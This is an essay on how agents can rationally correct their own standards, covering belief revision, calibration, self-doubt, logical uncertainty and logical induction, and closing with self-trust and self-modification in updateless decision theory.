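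Frege had worked with an inconsistent system for at least nine years without concluding that 0 = 1, because he was looking for proofs of things he had other reasons to believe. Russell's argument was short enough for him to check without a better system, and he replied within a week, accepting that his own was in serious trouble.

In an appendix to the second volume, Frege blamed Law V and weakened it so that, when comparing two conditions, one ignores whether their own extensions satisfy them. Stanisław Leśniewski later showed that the new law can't be true if there is more than one object, which makes it useless for arithmetic. The contradiction gave Frege a reason to change something, but the change he made left him no better off.

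In 1908 Russell and Ernst Zermelo published different solutions to the paradox. Russell's theory of types arranges things in levels and doesn't allow a class to contain anything from its own level or above. Zermelo's set theory, the ancestor of ZF, lets one use a condition to pick out members of an existing set, but not to collect everything that satisfies it. Law V can also be kept. In 1996 the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck proved that Frege's system is consistent with the law intact if one restricts the conditions allowed in it, but the resulting system is too weak for Frege's purposes. So the paradox didn't settle which of Frege's assumptions was at fault.

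Mathematicians judged the alternatives to Frege's system by how much mathematics they preserved, how natural their axioms were and whether anyone could find a new contradiction. They could have compared two consistent theories in the same way. The strong inconsistency claim overstates the contradiction's role, because the reasons for choosing Zermelo's axioms over Russell's types didn't come from the contradiction in Frege's system.

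Philosophy has its own version of this predicament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four claims about justification that can't all be true:

- Only another justified belief can justify a belief.
- No chain of justification goes round in a circle.
- Every chain of justification is finite.
- Some beliefs are justified.

Foundationalists reject the claim that only a justified belief can justify another, because they think some beliefs are self-evident. Coherentists accept some circles of justification, infinitists accept endless chains, and Paul Feyerabend's "anything goes" amounts to denying that any beliefs are justified. All agree that the four claims are inconsistent, but each rejects a different one.

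### What to give up first

Theories of belief revision treat this choice formally. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the most influential one in 1985. Suppose the forecaster believes that the barometer is falling, that a falling barometer means rain, and that it will stay dry. These three beliefs are jointly inconsistent. She can restore consistency by dropping any one of them, and logic doesn't determine which. In the theory, she therefore ranks her beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. If she trusts her reading of the barometer and a colleague's report of clear skies more than the old saying that a falling barometer means rain, she drops the saying.

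The 1985 theory represents an agent's beliefs by everything that follows from them, so it can't distinguish one inconsistent agent from another. Everything follows from a contradiction, so Frege's beliefs in 1901 would be the same set as those of an astrologer who contradicted himself about Mars. Later theories, including Sven Ove Hansson's, start from a list of basic beliefs and keep it separate from its consequences. Frege's axioms and the astrologer's beliefs are then different lists, and one can ask which item to remove from each. But choosing that item still requires a ranking or some other rule.

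Suppose the agent had such a ranking of its beliefs before it found the contradiction. Then the ranking is one of its standards, and the agent follows that standard when it drops the lowest-ranked belief. The contradiction justifies dropping a belief, and the ranking justifies the choice of which one. But if the ranking is fundamental, the agent has applied its fundamental standards instead of replacing them, just as a method that prescribes a new response after lightning remains the same method when lightning strikes.

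If the agent has no ranking of its standards, or if the ranking helps produce the contradiction, it can't use its old standards to decide how to resolve the contradiction. The contradiction gives it good reason to stop relying on the combination that failed, at least where the contradiction affects conclusions it needs, but doesn't justify adopting any particular replacement. For that, the agent needs a further reason, such as the replacement's better record or fewer doubtful assumptions, and a consistent agent can have such reasons too.

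## Can a consistent agent doubt its own reliability and correct itself?

An agent's own track record is the most familiar reason of this kind. Suppose the forecaster has announced a 0.9 chance of rain on 100 days without checking the outcomes. She then opens her log and finds that it rained on only 70 of them. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 90 per cent of the days to which she gives 0.9, on 30 per cent of the days to which she gives 0.3, and so on. This forecaster is overconfident, so she starts announcing 0.7 whenever her charts would previously have led her to announce 0.9. Her average squared error on the logged days was 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. With forecasts of 0.7, it would have been 0.21.

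Whether she has changed her standards depends on what she believed before she opened the log. One could say she has, because the same charts now lead her to a different credence. But her standards may always have covered evidence about herself, in which case she learned from the log as she would from a barometer.

Suppose the forecaster had a credence of 0.2 that the chance of rain is 0.7 on days when she announces 0.9, and a credence of 0.8 that it is 0.95. Her forecast of 0.9 was then coherent, since 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.9. Her log shows rain on 70 of 100 such days, which is about a hundred trillion times as likely if the chance is 0.7 as if it is 0.95. When she conditionalizes on the log, her credence in rain on such days falls almost exactly to 0.7, while her rule for learning stays the same.

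Now suppose she was certain that rain has a chance of 0.9 on each of those days, independently of the others. Her credences gave a log with 70 or fewer wet days a probability of about one in 40 million. But conditionalizing on that log can't make her less certain of the 0.9 chance, so she will announce 0.9 again tomorrow. She can move to 0.7 only by abandoning her standards, and by those standards the move would raise her expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.13.

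### Treating oneself as an instrument

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush gave a general rule for such corrections in *Second Guessing* (2009). In her example, you saw a murder and are 0.95 confident that John did it. You then learn that psychologists have found confident eyewitnesses to be overconfident. This finding is evidence about how reliable your confidence is, not about whether John did it.

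Write P for a person's credences and PR for objective probability. Roush represents the person's reliability about a claim q as PR(q | P(q) = x) = y, which means that q has an objective probability of y when the person's credence in it is x. For the forecaster, x is 0.9 and y is 0.7. Roush's condition linking the two levels is

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

If you suppose that your credence in q is x, and that q is y probable when your credence is x, then your credence in q on that supposition should be y. If you then learn that the supposition is true, you conditionalize and move to y. Roush derives this rule from the Principal Principle, which David Lewis defended in 1980 and which requires you to match your credences to what you take the objective chances to be. The rule can also raise your credence, if you learn that you have been underconfident.

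Roush argues that these corrections need not go on forever. The forecaster could ask how reliable her 0.7 is, but to answer she would need different evidence, namely a log of days on which she started at 0.9 and then corrected herself to 0.7. She has no such log yet, so she has no reason to correct herself again.

Often a person doesn't know how reliable she is. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush 2017) discusses a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport, then notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair people's thinking without their knowing it. Suppose her credence that she had enough fuel was 0.9, she thinks there is an even chance that her calculation was reliable, and she would treat an unreliable answer as a coin toss. Her new credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Treating an unreliable answer as a coin toss is the hardest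 assumption to justify, because she can't tell from the altimeter whether impaired pilots overestimate or underestimate their fuel.

### How much self-doubt is coherent?

Roush reports that Brian Skyrms and Teddy Seidenfeld believe she is "incoherent". She discusses an objection about a forecaster who is certain that her credence in rain is 0.9 and that, given this credence, the probability of rain is 0.7. Roush's condition requires the forecaster's credence to be 0.7, but it is 0.9. Roush replies that nobody should be certain what their own credences are, because that is an empirical matter like any other. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, she writes that the slightest uncertainty about one's own credences makes it coherent to attribute a large mismatch to oneself.

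Let B be the statement that the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.9 and that the probability of rain is 0.7 when she has that credence. If she obeys Roush's condition and gives B a credence of 0.99, her credence in rain can be at most 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.703. For her credence in rain to stay at 0.9, her credence in B can be at most 1/3. She can coherently have credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.99 in B if she violates Roush's condition, and Roush accepts that a person in this state violates the Principal Principle. But then her credence in rain given B is about 0.9, so conditionalizing on B won't lower her credence in rain to 0.7.

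Roush's rule therefore works for a forecaster who starts with a modest suspicion that she is unreliable and then finds evidence for it. It doesn't show how someone who is already almost sure that her credence of 0.9 should be 0.7, but hasn't changed it, could correct it by conditionalizing.

Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 for a similar limit. They discussed anti-experts, who tend to be wrong about some subject whichever view they take. For example, someone might be convinced that it rains exactly when her credence in rain is below 0.5. If she notices that her credence is 0.9, she should expect a dry day, but once her credence falls to 0.1, she should expect rain. Milder versions of this belief also fail. Someone who knows that her credence in rain is 0.9 must give "I am 0.9 confident of rain and it will stay dry" the same probability as "it will stay dry", which is 0.1, however bad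 her record is.

Egan and Elga concluded that strong evidence of your own unreliability should make you revise your beliefs until you no longer regard yourself as an anti-expert. In their example, a teacher's memory is failing. If he takes this into account, he might be 0.9 confident that a student is called Sarah, instead of 0.99. Suppose he then hears someone call her Kate, which he thinks is 20 times as likely if she isn't called Sarah. His credence falls from 0.9 to 0.31. If he had ignored his failing memory, it would have fallen only from 0.99 to 0.83.

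Roush objects that Egan and Elga don't explain why their agent should have started at 0.9. She argues that he has no reason to revise if he believes only that he *used* to be unreliable, and that he is incoherent if he believes he is unreliable now. But a belief about past unreliability can be a reason to revise. The forecaster's log covers forecasts she made from the same kind of charts and in the same way as today's. She can conclude that such charts warrant a credence of 0.7 and adopt it without ever believing her new forecast is too high.

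### When the doubt concerns logic

Coherent credences about rain can rise or fall with the evidence, but the laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) imagines proving a complicated theorem after having coffee with his friend Jocko. He checks the proof several times, his palms sweaty with excitement. A trusted colleague then tells him that Jocko has been slipping people a drug that causes reasoning errors in 99 per cent of those who take it, and that most of them notice only sweaty palms.

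Christensen thinks it would be irrational for him to remain certain of the theorem even if the proof is correct. He can't infer from his proof that the drug hasn't affected him, because he would be relying on the reasoning that the drug may have distorted. But a coherent agent's credence in a theorem is 1 given any evidence, so conditionalizing on the colleague's report doesn't lower that credence.

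Christensen traces the problem to a conflict between three ideals. An agent's credences should respect logic, fit the evidence, and reflect what the agent believes about the reliability of its own thinking. An agent that is even slightly unsure of its own reasoning can't satisfy all three. Even a perfect reasoner faces this conflict, since a flawless record doesn't prove that the next step is flawless. Christensen compares the conflict to the one between simplicity and fit with the data in science, where both remain ideals even though scientists sometimes have to sacrifice some of one or the other.

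In Christensen's *Rationality for the Self-Aware* (2021), a pilot who may be short of oxygen has correctly deduced a conclusion from two facts that a reliable friend gave her. Christensen thinks she should become less confident of the conclusion but not of the facts, although this makes her incoherent. Some philosophers avoid this conflict between coherence and self-doubt by denying that the possible lack of oxygen should affect her confidence, and others by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Christensen accepts the conflict, as he did in his reply to Elga.

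If he is right, a justified correction can produce incoherence. Suppose he lowers his credence in the theorem from 1 to 0.6. Because the theorem is true in every possible case, his penalty is certain to rise from 0 to 0.16. By the same standard that made repairing incoherent credences a guaranteed improvement, this correction is sure to make his credences worse, even though he has an excellent reason to make it. The strong inconsistency claim is wrong here about which comes first, because his credences became incoherent only when he corrected them.

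### Deferring to someone who is unsure

The pilot and the coffee drinker doubt their reasoning, but an agent can also reason perfectly and still be unsure what its evidence supports. Jane is in this position when the unmarked clock reads 4:21 and she gives 4:20, 4:21 and 4:22 a credence of 1/3 each. If the clock had read 4:20, the rational credences would have been 1/3 each for 4:19, 4:20 and 4:21. Since she can't rule out 4:20, she can't be sure that her credences are the rational ones.

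It seems obvious that she should defer to whatever credences are rational in her situation, so if she supposes that certain credences are rational, she should adopt them under that supposition. But her own credences, which give 1/3 to 4:21, are rational only if the clock reads 4:21. If she supposes that they are rational, she should therefore be certain that it reads 4:21, whereas deferring to them would make her only 1/3 confident. In 2013 Elga proposed that she should instead adopt the rational credences *conditional on their being rational*. Her credence in 4:21 and the one she defers to are then both 1, and the conflict disappears.

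But the repaired principle permits harmful deference. Jane has credence 2/3 in the claim that the clock reads 4:20 or 4:22, so her expected penalty is 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22. Suppose a device could set her credence to the rational value, whatever that is, without letting her infer anything from it. If the clock reads 4:20 or 4:22, the claim is true but the rational credence is 1/3. If it reads 4:21, the claim is false but the rational credence is 2/3. With the device, her penalty would be 4/9, or about 0.44, in all three cases, which is double what she expects without it.

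In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Kevin Dorst and four colleagues identified when deferring to an expert is worthwhile. Their condition is that for any quantity and any threshold t, if you suppose that the expert's estimate of the quantity is at least t, your own estimate should also be at least t. They proved that you meet this condition exactly when you would prefer to make every decision using the expert's credences instead of your own. The condition is also equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours. Jane fails the condition because if she supposes that the rational credence in her claim is at least 2/3, she can infer that the clock reads 4:21 and that the claim is false.

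The expert doesn't have to be sure that he is reliable. Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.5, and she knows that a cautious colleague gives it 0.8 before every wet day and 0.2 before every dry one. He doesn't know how reliable he is. She meets the condition, because supposing that his credence is at least 0.8 makes her certain of rain. If she copies his credence, her expected penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.04. She can prove this in advance, but the proof relies on what she already believes about him.

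### Certain of being calibrated

In the long run, every coherent forecaster is in a similar position to the one who was sure of her 0.9. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid considered a forecaster who has coherent credences about the whole future of the weather and sees each day's outcome before she announces a probability of rain for the next. We can select days by any rule that uses only what she knows when she makes each forecast, such as "the days on which I announce about 0.9". If the rule selects infinitely many days, she must be certain that the proportion of wet days among them will converge to her average forecast for those days.

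The proof treats forecasting as a fair game. Each chosen day's score is 1 minus her forecast if it rains, and 0 minus her forecast if it doesn't. The expected score is zero every day by her own credences, whatever has happened so far. In a fair game with limited stakes, the average result per round tends to zero with probability 1.

Persistent miscalibration is still possible. Oakes (1985) showed how to construct, for any forecasting rule, a climate in which it fails. For example, rain might have a chance of only 0.1 whenever the forecaster announces 0.9. She can understand this description, but she has to give it a probability of zero. If she changes her credences to allow for it, she will have a new forecasting rule, and Oakes's construction will produce another climate in which that rule fails. Similarly, when an agent added Con(T) to its theory, it acquired a new consistency statement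 that it couldn't prove.

Dawid thought that his theorem had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence. The consequence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, is that a forecaster who sees every outcome must not revise her forecasts because of a finite record, however bad it is. Her forecast is already her credence given the whole record, so a further correction would conflict with it.

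The result is less damaging than it sounds for a forecaster with some initial self-doubt. Consider the forecaster who gave probability 0.2 to the hypothesis that the chance of rain is only 0.7 when she forecasts 0.9. If she had seen the outcomes as they came in, and seven of the first ten days were wet, her forecast for the next such day would already have fallen to about 0.73, so she would never have made a hundred forecasts of 0.9. Even a tiny doubt can be enough. If she starts with odds of a million to one that the chance is 0.9 and not 0.7, then after 70 wet days in 100 the odds are nearly five to one in favour of 0.7.

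Roush avoids Dawid's consequence by representing reliability with a separate probability function, so that the forecaster can learn about her reliability as she learns about anything else. This explains how she can correct forecasts she made before she knew her record. But the theorem still applies to the corrected forecasts, so if she is coherent and sees every outcome, she will be just as certain that they are calibrated in the long run.

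### Is that certainty arrogant?

Bayesian agents expect to be calibrated, and convergence theorems show that they are also certain that, given unlimited data, their credences will converge to the truth about any hypothesis concerning the data. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argued that this makes a kind of arrogance "rationally mandatory" ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

Suppose an agent is open-minded about a hypothesis, so that whatever it has observed, some further data could push its credence above 0.5 and other data could push it below. If the two kinds of data alternated forever, the agent would never settle. Belot showed that sequences on which the agent never settles are typical in the topological sense. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite record has an extension with no continuation in the set. The sequences on which the agent stays on one side of 0.5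 from day 100 onwards form a nowhere dense set, because more data could always push it across. The same holds for every other day, so even taken together, the sequences on which the agent ever settles are topologically small, yet the agent has to be certain that it will get one of them.

One can reply that topological size is a poor guide to what to expect. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1. But the set of sequences in which that proportion approaches any limit is topologically small. Anyone who expects a topologically typical sequence must therefore expect the proportion of heads never to settle down, and few people would consider that expectation humble.

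Elga, in *Bayesian Humility* (2016), replied that Belot's argument depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Without that rule, a Bayesian may give some credence to never reaching the truth. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), also proposed modest credences in answer to Belot. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that such modesty can be worse than pride, because it allows an agent to converge to certainty in something false. *Pride and Probability* (2024) narrows Belot's charge by showing that convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several classes of learning problem, although every sufficiently complex class includes problems for which it isn't.

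Even if Elga's reply succeeds, an agent can admit that it may fail forever and still be unable to notice the failure, let alone correct it.

### Checking the model from outside

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that good Bayesian statisticians check and correct their models as well as updating within them. After updating, they test whether the model could plausibly have produced the data. If the test goes badly, they change the model, even if they gave no alternative any probability beforehand.

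The stubborn forecaster could do this with her log. She simulates 1,000 logs of 100 days each, with a 0.9 chance of rain every day, and counts the wet days. Almost certainly, none of the simulated logs has as few as 70. Conditionalizing could never have made her give up the model, because she had no other model to compare it with. The simulation shows her that her model fits badly, but it doesn't give her a replacement. She may suspect that her charts are out of date, or that wet days come in clusters, but she has to invent a new model to express either suspicion.

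A committed Bayesian could answer that she should have started with some credence in every possible model. Gelman and Shalizi think this misdescribes what statisticians do or could do, because nobody can list all the models in advance. If every model on the list is wrong, updating tends to make the agent nearly certain of the one that fits best, and updating alone would give her no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

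Neither forecaster is a counterexample to the no-proof claim. The one who doubted herself can prove, before she opens the log, that reading it will lower her expected penalty for the next such day from 0.09 to about 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.08. But her proof uses credences and a learning rule that she keeps. The stubborn forecaster does have to replace hers to correct herself, if they are fundamental, and they imply that the change will raise her expected penalty by 0.04 a day.

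The strong inconsistency claim is harder to defend. The stubborn forecaster's model was consistent and her credences were coherent, but she had a good reason to drop them once the simulation went badly. Defenders can protect the claim by replying, plausibly, that she must have cared about such tests all along, so the tests belonged to her fundamental standards and only her model changed. But epistemic standards, as defined at the start, determine particular beliefs for any body of evidence, and her habit of testing models didn't determine which model she would invent next. So either she had no complete standards before she invented that model, or she added to her standards by inventing it.

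## Can an agent with limited computing power expect its later reasoning to be better?

The forecaster who had to invent a new weather model needed time to think, but she didn't need more weather data. A coherent agent would not need that time, because it already knows everything that follows from what it knows.

Suppose someone asks her whether 1,000,009 is prime and gives her a few seconds. About one number in 14 near a million is prime. 1,000,009 is odd, doesn't end in 5, and has digits that add to 10, so 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. About 27 per cent of the numbers that pass those tests are prime, so she sets her credence at 0.27. She then tries 7, 11 and 13, gets a remainder each time, and moves to 0.38. If she keeps testing primes in order, her credence will climb to about 0.73 before she reaches 293, which divides the number.

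Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the program's input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, no amount of thinking will tell us the output. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we can find the output by reasoning alone, so our uncertainty is logical.

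The laws of probability can handle only the forecaster's uncertainty about the coin. As in the case of the drugged coffee, they require certainty about every theorem, so she must be as sure that 1,000,009 is composite as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. One could require certainty only once she has found a proof, as several authors have proposed, but that leaves open what credence she should have before then.

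### Does ignorance of arithmetic count as inconsistency?

By the usual definition, her credence of 0.27 is incoherent. 1,000,009 is necessarily composite, so a credence of 0 that it is prime is guaranteed to be more accurate. But this guarantee doesn't help her, because she would have to factorise the number to discover it, and by then she would already know that the number isn't prime. By contrast, she could find the fault in her credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain just by adding them.

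Outright beliefs can be inconsistent too. Leonhard Euler listed 1,000,009 as a prime and later corrected himself. Until then, his beliefs about arithmetic implied a contradiction, so he was inconsistent. He found the mistake by doing more arithmetic, and nobody would say that he changed his standards.

If ignorance of this kind counts as inconsistency, every agent with finite computing power is inconsistent, and calling an agent inconsistent no longer distinguishes good agents from bad ones. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a more useful test, in which a case is possible for a person until she has ruled it out. By that test, the forecaster may give 0.27 to "prime" and 0.73 to "composite", but not 0.27 and 0.9.

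### Probabilities that change by thinking

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, saw by 1950 that full coherence was too demanding for a limited reasoner, and he proposed a weaker condition. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone. In chess, one of his examples, both players can see the whole board, but a player's credence that a move wins can change several times as she looks further ahead.

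The forecaster can treat her next few divisions much as she treated the barometer. Before she tries 7, 11 and 13, she thinks there is a 0.28 probability that at least one of them divides the number, which would take her credence to 0. If none does, her credence will rise to 0.38. Her expected credence after the divisions is therefore 0.72 × 0.38, or about 0.27, which is also her present credence. Her expected penalty by squared error is 0.20 if she stops now and 0.17 if she does the three divisions first, so she expects to gain by doing them, unless the improvement is too small to justify the time.

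For this number, she would have been wrong. Her actual penalty rises from 0.07 to 0.14 after the three divisions and to about 0.53 just before she tries 293. More thought lowers her penalty on average across the numbers that look like this one to her at the start.

She could work all this out because she knew from number theory how often each test eliminates a candidate. For most open questions, we don't know such frequencies. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one participant asked what principle justifies thinking that P ≠ NP is more likely true than false. (P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.) Another suggested that people reason as they do about a lost wallet. If you search your pockets and don't find it, you conclude that you probably left it at home. Similarly, mathematicians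 become more confident of the conjecture after searching the most likely places for a disproof without finding one. This participant admitted that the idea was vague, but liked it because it doesn't assume that anyone knows all the consequences of their beliefs.

### What Dai asked for

In the thread, Wei Dai described what he wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. He imagined an AI with a "math intuition module" that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. If this module were given a description of the beliefs that a copy of itself would have after running for longer or with more memory, it should assign a high probability to those beliefs being closer to the truth than its own. The AI could then conclude that thinking more is generally worthwhile, leaving aside the resources it uses, and that it is safe to build a more powerful version of itself.

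This is weaker than what the Löbian obstacle blocks, because the module doesn't have to prove that everything its copy concludes is true. But the module has to form beliefs about its own beliefs, which can lead to paradoxes.

### A function that almost describes itself

In 1936 Alfred Tarski published a proof that no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language. Such a definition would make it possible to write a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability and found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called a "loophole".

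The goal was coherent credences over a language that has a symbol for those credences. The condition was that if the agent's credence in a statement lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. To see how this avoids paradox, let G be the sentence "my credence in G is below 0.5".

1. If the agent's credence in G were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of G. Its credence would then be 1.
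2. If its credence were above 0.5, it would be certain of that too, and so certain that G is false. Its credence would then be 0.
3. So its credence in G is exactly 0.5.

The agent can't be certain that its credence in G is exactly 0.5, because it would then be certain that G is false. It can be certain that the figure lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, or within any narrower range with 0.5 strictly inside, but it can't tell whether the figure is below 0.5. The agent needs this tiny gap in its self-knowledge to remain consistent. Someone in the thread defended the gap on the grounds that exact comparisons between the rounded numbers inside a computer are rather silly.

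The four authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such credences exist. Their proof matches each candidate set of credences with the sets that would describe it correctly. The theorem guarantees that at least one set describes itself correctly, but gives no way to compute it.

Christiano reported a related result in the thread. He and his colleagues had an algorithm, P, with the following property. If P supposes that its own credence in a statement lies between a and b, its credence in the statement on that supposition is also in that range, with some slack at the endpoints. But P needed a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops. They also could not produce an algorithm that both had the property and was certain of having it. This is a serious gap for self-trust, because an agent deciding whether to rely on its later self has to go by what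 it believes about itself.

Dai objected that this looked very different from his requirement. He thought P had to be more like a reasoner's credence than like reality, where a mathematical statement is presumably either true or false. Christiano replied that he and his colleagues meant P to play the role of truth, and that having a notion of truth seemed like the first step. The module needs such a notion to express the claim that a copy's beliefs would be closer to the truth.

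### A market in mathematical statements

The best-known answer to Dai's question came three years later from Garrabrant and colleagues, who treat credences as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.5 means that traders can buy or sell shares at 50 cents. A slow theorem-prover announces new theorems day by day, and the prices should reflect its results before it announces them.

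Each trader is a program that reads the prices and places orders. Its running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n, the usual standard for an efficient program. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so it can't jump from buying a hundred shares to selling a hundred the instant the price crosses 0.5.

A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never pass some fixed amount. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. The older requirement behind probability theory was that nobody should be able to devise a set of bets that an agent is sure to lose. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker who knows one logical fact the agent doesn't can always devise such bets. The new criterion considers only efficient bookmakers.

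A logical inductor calculates a trader's possible gains by valuing its shares under every assignment of true and false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and the theorems announced so far. A trader with one share in A and one in not-A therefore owns exactly $1, even if nobody can ever prove either, and the two prices have to approach a total of 1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only when someone proved a statement would measure the chance that the statement gets proved, not the chance that it is true.

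For example, suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7". A trader can keep selling these shares. If about one digit in ten is a 7, it collects 20 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. It can wait for the theorem-prover to settle earlier bets before placing more, and stake only a small part of its wealth each time. Its winnings would grow without limit, so the price can't stay at 20 cents. If no efficient program can predict the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents.

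To construct such a market, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all the efficient traders into one "supertrader", which includes more of them every day, and set prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. Continuity guarantees that such prices exist and also resolves the paradoxes. If a statement amounts to "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents", its price approaches 50 cents over time, and no trader can react sharply enough near 50 cents to profit.

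They had collected 17 properties people have wanted in a logically uncertain reasoner. They designed the algorithm to satisfy only two, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and proved that ten others follow, including calibration and a version of self-trust. It's impressive that resistance to exploitation implies so many other properties, although most of them hold only in the long run.

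Two results matter for agents that want better standards. First, a logical inductor can recover from certainty, which the stubborn forecaster couldn't do by conditionalizing. It may be certain of something one day and give up that certainty the next, as long as it doesn't keep making such mistakes in a pattern that an efficient program could detect.

Second, let T′ be any consistent theory whose axioms a computer could list, even one much stronger than the theory the theorem-prover uses. As the days pass, the inductor's credence that T′ has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length approaches 1, even if that length grows as fast as any computable function of the day. A consistent agent that relies on proof can't prove a stronger theory consistent, but an inductor can become almost sure that it will never run into a contradiction in one, for much the same reason that mathematicians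 trust ZF.

### What the self-trust theorem requires

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be a list of statements, one for each day, and let P_n be the inductor's credences on day n. Choose a later day m for each n, and a threshold p_n. Write E_n for the inductor's expectation on day n, where a claim counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is that, as n grows,

E_n(φ_n is true and P_m(φ_n) > p_n) ≥ p_n × E_n(P_m(φ_n) > p_n),

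up to an error that shrinks to zero. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the inductor thinks there is a fair chance that its later credence will be above it. Then, on the supposition that it will be, the inductor is already at least about 0.7 confident of the statement. The exact conditions are as follows:

- An efficient program can write out the nth statement.
- The later day m is given by a rule f, with m = f(n) greater than n, and a program can compute f(n) in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of f(n) itself.
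- The threshold may depend on prices up to day n, if an efficient program can calculate it from them and it varies continuously with them.
- "Above the threshold" is slightly blurred. A later credence only just above p_n counts partly, and it counts fully once it exceeds p_n by a small margin that an efficient program has fixed in advance.
- The inductor is computable, and the theory is strong enough to describe its calculations.

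A trader that spots a violation of the inequality can profit from it. On day n it buys a share in "φ_n is true and the later price is above 70 cents" and sells 0.7 of a share in "the later price is above 70 cents". Because the inequality fails, the sale brings in more than the purchase costs. If the later price is not above 70 cents, both holdings are worthless and the trader keeps the difference. If it is above 70 cents, the trader in effect holds a share in φ_n and owes 70 cents, so it sells the share for more than it owes. If violations of a fixed size continued forever, its profits would be unlimited. The condition on f ensures that the trader can tell, on day m, which of its bets are due.

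The threshold is blurred because φ_n can be a statement about the inductor's own later credence. If φ_n amounts to "my credence in this on day m will be 0.7 or less", then a credence even slightly above 0.7 on that day would make φ_n false. With a sharp threshold, the inductor would have to distrust its later self whenever it couldn't rule out such a credence.

This is the condition Dorst and his four colleagues found for worthwhile deference, except that it applies to one statement at a time and holds only approximately. An agent that meets it for a statement and for its negation expects its later credence in that statement to be at least as accurate as its present one. So a logical inductor does roughly what Dai wanted. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes logical inductors as having "strong trust in their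 own reasoning".

The theorem covers an infinite list of statements and holds only in the limit, so it implies nothing about 1,000,009 on day 5. One can replace the prices on the first trillion days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the rate of convergence are poor, that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and that it has no means of selecting which questions to work on. An agent with a deadline has to do better on all three. Logical induction isn't the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage asked for in 1967, which would account for the time and effort that thinking takes.

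### Why leave yourself alone?

Expecting to have better beliefs later is different from being content to let one's later self act. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, is about the second. In their sense, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it doesn't prefer to modify that version when it has the chance.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Dai introduced in 2009. Most agents update their credences on what they observe and then choose the best action. An updateless agent keeps its original credences and asks which action would be the best response to this observation, judged from before it observed anything. In a later version of the theory, the agent chooses all its responses at once. It is then easy to show that such an agent has no use for self-modification, but there is no trust involved, since it has already made every decision. The more interesting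 theorem concerns the original version, which chooses one response at a time without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. It has five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification.* A self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't make that response a further self-modification.
- *Fairness.* Rewiring yourself to respond in some way is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire yourself and responding that way anyway.
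- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that it will choose by its own rule, though not what it will choose.
- *Coordination.* The agent is certain that the response its rule picks for one observation is also part of the best pair of responses to two.
- *Faith in the maximum.* The agent expects at least as much from "whatever the calculation of the best pair picks" as from the best pair itself.

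Given these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Fairness implies that a modification is worth the same as some pair of ordinary actions, so it is worth no more than the best pair. Faith in the maximum implies that the agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair by leaving the second action to the calculation. Coordination and self-knowledge then imply that the agent expects its later self to take that action without being modified.

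The coordination assumption excludes cases like the following. Someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of choosing, and then offers the same choice again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two-thirds sure that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red is the better choice each time, and it ends up with $5. Such an agent would like to rewire itself. The fairness assumption excludes the $10 bribe for adopting an axiom about infinite sets, because there the agent gains from being rewired and not from anything it does afterwards.

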